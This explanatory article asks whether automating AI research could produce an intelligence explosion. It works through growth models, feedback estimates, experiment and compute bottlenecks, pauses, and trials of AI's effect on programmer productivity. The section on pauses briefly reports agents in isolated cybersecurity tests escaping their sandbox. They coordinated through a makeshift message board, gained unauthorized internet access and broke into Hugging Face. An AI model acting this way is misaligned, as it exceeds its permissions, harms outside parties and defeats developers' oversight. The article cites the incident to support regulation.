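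Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a higher estimate from historical data on three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) base much of their case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on these numbers, though they describe the uncertainty as substantial. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

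### When AI does the research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which the production function includes. Better machines increase research effort, but the problems left after each round are harder, so progress accelerates only if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty.

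Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. When its programs become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Research effort *R* is then proportional to *A*, and substituting *A* for *R* in the formula gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*a* − *b*)

The growth rate rises as the technology improves if *a* is greater than *b*, and falls if *a* is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before it. That is 0.71 times as long when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, and 1.41 times as long when the values are swapped. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

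| | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = *b* | *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Ten doublings in all | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

AI does all the research in all three columns, so full automation does not by itself produce an explosion, but it could still give progress a large one-time boost. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

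Chan and colleagues estimate that if the returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this kind of model describes a growing supply of labor, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors smarter. But it is a lower bound only if nothing else limits the research.

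### How strong the feedback is now

AI still does only part of the research, so doubling AI's efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is already strong enough for progress to accelerate even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the abilities of AI models. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the returns to research effort are 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

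To estimate the actual increase, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

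Cunningham and colleagues think even the 9 percent is probably too high, because people are likely to overestimate how much AI helps them and labor is only one of the inputs to research. In METR's survey, technical workers reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 percent per point. At that rate, the feedback would have to become roughly four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, says it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

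But if efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, which Anthropic's reported gain would already exceed. If the returns are 0.37, acceleration couldn't sustain itself in this model even if AI did all the research. Whether it can therefore depends on estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which differ for the reasons Epoch AI and others have given.

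Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found the same weakness in another model. He separates improvements that let AI do a larger share of research tasks from those that let it do more work per unit of computation on tasks it can already do. Acceleration sustains itself only if each kind of improvement is fast enough on its own. He estimates that the first probably is, while the second, efficiency, is borderline. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of runs. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

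These models have researchers in common as well as data. Whitfill helped produce both the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues and the estimate of returns that Chan and colleagues use, and Davidson is one of Chan's coauthors. The models' shared conclusion that an explosion is possible is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Forecasting full automation is also different from forecasting acceleration. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of 60 percent or more that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. METR's 2025 pilot study collected forecasts about the pace of progress instead. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 percent. The forecasts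 are nearly a year apart, but someone could hold both views if they expected automated researchers to face the same limits as human researchers.

### Whether experiments need more computing

The main dispute is over how much the need for experiments would limit automated research. Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas for better training methods, which takes computing power. Moravec imagined ten people with a supercomputer each. Millions of automated researchers would instead share the machines that thousands of people used before. The automated researchers would also run on those machines, which would leave less computing power for their experiments.

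How much extra researchers speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Suppose the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Under the square-root rule from Moravec's model, research effort rises about 32-fold. If instead every idea needs a test of a fixed size, and researchers were already short of computing power, research effort hardly rises.

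Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth, using changes in the relative cost of staff and computing at AI companies. Their results were inconclusive, but they found that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software research can't produce an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

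The transformer's advantage over older designs was small in small experiments and grew with their size, so a laboratory limited to small experiments might miss the transformer's successor. But researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and AI might help them do it better. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and the final training of the models it released only 10 percent, so OpenAI clearly considers experiments important.

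A shortage of computing power could also limit how much new discoveries help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm has no effect until training runs become large enough to use it. AI researchers could then invent excellent algorithms and see little improvement until more data centers were built. But past algorithms may have worked best at large scale because researchers knew that larger computers were coming and looked for methods to suit them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit the computers they already have.

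### Tasks that AI can't speed up

Automation can also speed up one part of the work while another part limits overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI doesn't improve. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can get only twice as fast.

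These limits are less serious if AI keeps taking over new tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and three co-authors, 2026) models research on both software and hardware. It finds that automation can produce explosive growth even while humans still do some tasks, if it spreads quickly enough in both fields. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they will slow the rest.

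Training data is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. In biology, a computer often can't check them, and a laboratory experiment may take weeks.

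AI research could accelerate without bringing human-level AI much closer. A system might become extremely good at making training cheaper, which is easy to measure, while improving slowly at tasks where success is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. It could still spread to other abilities, for example if the system discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

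### The time each round takes

The column with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 in the table of doublings has another problem. If each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, the twentieth takes 12 hours, and infinitely many fit into three and a half years. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord says the limit would be the generation time, which is the time an AI system needs to produce its successor and put it to work.

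Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. In the same column, every doubling after the fifth would take less than three months. Growth can head toward infinity by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero, and that isn't guaranteed, however clever the AI researchers are.

Progress can still be very fast when each generation takes a fixed time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first improves efficiency twofold, the second fourfold, the third eightfold and the fourth 16-fold. After a year, efficiency has grown 1,024-fold. Ord's argument therefore rules out the most extreme growth curves but not the acceleration that worries Chan and colleagues.

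Developers may also find ways to shorten the wait. They can keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again, and they can train models more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far these methods can go.

### Money, people and machines

Until AI does most of the research, the pace of research depends on how fast laboratories can add people and computers. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are now investing a larger share of the American economy than the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project did combined.

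Some AI investment goes directly to automating research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for AI that improves itself. The large AI companies have roughly tripled their revenue each year, but investors still fund most of their spending. Their budgets therefore depend on investors' expectations of AI as well as on sales.

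This growth can't last, because a company with 3,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would employ more than 2 million after six years. Once research effort stops growing, the production function implies that progress will slow. With *b* at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.41 times as long as the one before. Progress would also slow if effort kept growing but at a lower rate. If growth in effort fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year and the returns were 1, the growth of efficiency would eventually fall to 1.5-fold a year as well. Progress will therefore probably slow when the investment boom ends, unless AI itself makes a large contribution to research.

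Better AI can also sustain the boom by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips to develop still better AI. In Davidson's 2026 model, this economic feedback adds to the feedback from automated research, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Based on the figures for Anthropic, automated research supplies a little over half of the feedback needed for this. Nobody has yet estimated whether economic feedback could supply the rest. Economic feedback would also be slower, because companies need years to build chip factories and data centers.

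Physical limits could interrupt this cycle. Data centers need large amounts of electricity and enough fast memory to keep their processors supplied with data. Local opposition is already a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that communities in the United States forced developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers canceled projects worth $85 billion.

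Prizes and shared benchmarks can speed up research without much money. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert, and no entry got further than eight miles. The next year, five vehicles completed a course of more than 130 miles. The teams would have improved somewhat without a race, so we can't tell how much the prize contributed. A shared test also lets many groups, and now many AI agents, try ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work. A test helps less when it measures the wrong thing, and AI models with high benchmark scores have not always made people more productive at work.

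### Pauses as a brake

Developers and governments could also slow research deliberately. Ord lists possible rules, including compulsory pauses when AI reaches set levels of ability, limits on how much it may improve in a month, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. One reason for such rules is that AI systems have already escaped their developers' control during tests. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation, but the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

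How long a pause delays AI depends on what is paused. If a laboratory halts its research for six months while chip production continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, the world has 1.8 times as much AI computing power when the research resumes. The laboratory can then make up some of the lost time, for the same reason that Moravec's researchers gained by waiting for cheaper computers. A pause in building data centers would not provide this extra computing power. Delaying the release of a finished model reduces the revenue that would have paid for more chips.

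A pause by one developer slows the whole field only if its competitors stop too, or if they depended on its discoveries. If research were moving ten times faster than today, a five-week pause would hold back as much progress as a year's pause would now. But an explosion could be well under way before anyone outside the company noticed, since developers use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to require reports on how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms are improving. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which is needed to estimate the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

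## Measured effects of AI on the speed of research

Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends partly on how much AI already speeds it up. The most reliable way to measure this is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare how long they take. So far researchers have done this mainly for programming, which is only part of AI research.

### Controlled trials of programmers

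Early trials found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 percent faster on artificial tasks. In the trial with the largest gain, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on real work instead.

The study's 16 programmers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code is public. They listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, that took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. Because they defined the tasks before the toss, AI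 couldn't appear to help merely by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Their forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6, so their mistake was about AI in particular. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

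Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it giving the AI instructions, waiting for its answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

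The models in that trial are now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut working time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, so neither result rules out zero effect.

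METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many people no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join kept back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts three of them to six minutes each but doesn't speed up the others. AI reduces the total from 10 hours to 7.3, a cut of 27 percent. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured cut is zero.

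Other problems make the result hard to interpret. METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which also discouraged people from taking part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. VibecodedThis wrote in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that the follow-up never happened, but METR has published data from it.

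METR is considering running shorter and better-paid trials, or returning to tasks that the experimenters choose. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruiting even harder.

### What happened in workplaces

Studying people at their normal work avoids the problem of recruiting them, but the people who use AI most may differ from the rest in other ways. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

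The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and subtracted the change among other developers whose use of AI had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more.

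Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the estimated gain depends on the method. Two methods that compared developers only with those who had not yet started using AI gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He et al. think these estimates are too low, because both methods treat a general rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI, when AI had probably caused it. They also expect few companies to gain more than this one, because it had embraced AI and put no limit on spending. By April 2026 it was paying $856 a month per developer for one tool alone.

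Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. As in METR's first trial, AI helped less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain was statistically uncertain.

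The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 percent. The rate of undone changes does not suggest a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reflect faults that take longer to appear.

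Code for AI research shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. By the end of the period it covers, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without such traces. For pull requests with traces, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

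### From code to finished software

A company that merges twice as many code changes may not deliver twice as much to its customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, at each stage from writing code to releasing a product. They studied three generations of tools: programs that complete lines of code as a developer types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

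| Measure of output | Developers using all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every stage from writing code to releasing software. Lines of code rose more than 17-fold, while releases rose by 30 percent, so the measure that is easiest to count is also the most misleading. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

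They also looked for effects on users in four large app marketplaces. More new apps were released from the middle of 2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code for training AI models.

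People might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on programming tools without AI. These checks can't rule out the bias the way random assignment could.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

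None of these studies measures research itself, which includes deciding what to try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on such research directly, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference.

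One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for GPU experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

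The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own but abandoned them after small, badly designed tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

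Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators what they expected. The collaborators gave a median chance of 30 percent for a paper good enough to accept. Nearly all who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen. The collaborators were therefore too pessimistic about engineering, the part of research that AI now does well.

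Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. However, both papers in this study exceeded the conference's page limit, which is a fault regardless of the graders' preferences. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as badly on one of the questions.

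The result matters less if AI companies make most of their progress on problems with a clear score, such as making training cheaper, because agents already do very well on those. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the companies' research involves such problems. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers.

### What AI companies report about themselves

The largest figures come from AI companies, which can see their own research but also profit from appearing to make rapid progress. Figures in this part are self-reported unless another source is given. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

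An independent study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. The researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to public work by 170,000 developers. Anthropic's figure is much higher, as one might expect from a company that makes an AI coding tool, and it is also newer. Neither figure measures speed, because someone who lets AI write all their code may still spend the day checking it.

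Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The index rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in 2026, but it does not measure the speed of research. It would rise even if Claude led the work no faster than the people it replaced.

Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while keeping the code correct. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

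The 52-fold speedup is in how fast the finished program runs. It doesn't measure how quickly Claude wrote the program or how much research accelerated. The starting code also left a lot of room for improvement, and the code for a company's main training runs probably leaves much less.

Estimates of overall productivity come from staff's own reports. gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026 and the median respondent thought Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues used this figure in their feedback calculation. Programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, so such a poll can't establish a fourfold gain. It is still some evidence of a change, because the models are much better than those in the trial and the staff use them every day.

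Anthropic also tested research judgment. It took points in past projects where a researcher had chosen what to do next, asked Claude to choose instead, and had AI models judge which choice was better. Mythos Preview's choice was rated better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But Wiblin explains that Anthropic had picked cases in which the researcher had gone in the wrong direction. Where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's choice was rated better only 20 percent of the time. Claude would therefore improve on 42 percent of all choices even if half of them were mistakes.

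### How a large gain on tasks becomes a small gain overall

Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 40 percent of the work runs 52 times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4/52 = 0.608 of the original time, so it runs about 1.6 times faster. The accelerated part now takes only about 1 percent of the working day, so speeding it up further would save almost no time.

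| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 52 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

To double the pace of research, AI has to remove at least half of the time research used to take. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would require removing three quarters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, and most of the measured gains are in engineering. The table also shows why progress could seem slow for years and then jump. If automated tasks become instant, raising their share from 40 to 80 percent triples the overall speed, and raising it from 80 to 95 percent then quadruples that speed.

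The formula leaves out the new work that AI creates. If the 52-fold gain on 40 percent of the work also added checking that took 10 percent of the original time, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.6 times to 1.4 times. This has already happened to some extent at Anthropic. The company itself cites Amdahl's law because human review of Claude's code has become its bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

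Demirer and colleagues estimated how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human work at the next stage. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero when one can't replace the other at all, and they put it at 0.25. If code and human work count equally, this gives

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

With human work held at 1, doubling the code raises the output of that stage by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give a ceiling. The ceiling would rise only if AI also took over more of the human work, as AI reviewers have started to do.

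### Whether the pace of progress has changed

If AI were making research much faster, AI models should be improving much faster too. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. After two years of steady growth on that index, Mythos Preview brought roughly six months' worth of progress in three months. This shocked Wiblin, because the pace of progress would have doubled if the change had lasted.

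Progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months as Anthropic improved the model further, even though its staff were already using Mythos Preview in their research. The full five months produced roughly eight months' worth of progress. Wiblin thinks the jump probably came from the model's size, rumored to be five times that of its predecessors. Two measurements two months apart can't settle the question, and better research tools may take longer than that to affect a finished model.

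Researchers have also become much more productive in the past without AI progress speeding up. One told Wiblin that some work he spent a year on as a doctoral student a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because people share so much code. That is roughly a 365-fold gain on those tasks. Wiblin thinks such gains have only kept AI progress roughly constant, because the remaining problems became harder.

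Showing that AI had accelerated research would require comparing progress over at least one full cycle, from one very large model to the next, and subtracting what extra staff and computing power contributed. A faster rise in test scores would not be enough, because developers have also been adding staff and chips, and a new model that is much larger than the last can produce a jump on its own. It would be strong evidence if a company's algorithms improved twice as fast for a year or more while its staff and its computing power for experiments stayed about the same.

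An AI company could also run a trial on its own research. It could randomly assign some projects to teams without AI, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams used it. The company would lose time on the projects without AI, which is probably why none has published such a trial. But if the gains are as large as staff believe, the trial might not need many projects. The 246 tasks in METR's first trial were enough to distinguish a 19 percent slowdown from no effect, and a fourfold gain would cut the time by 75 percent, a much larger effect.
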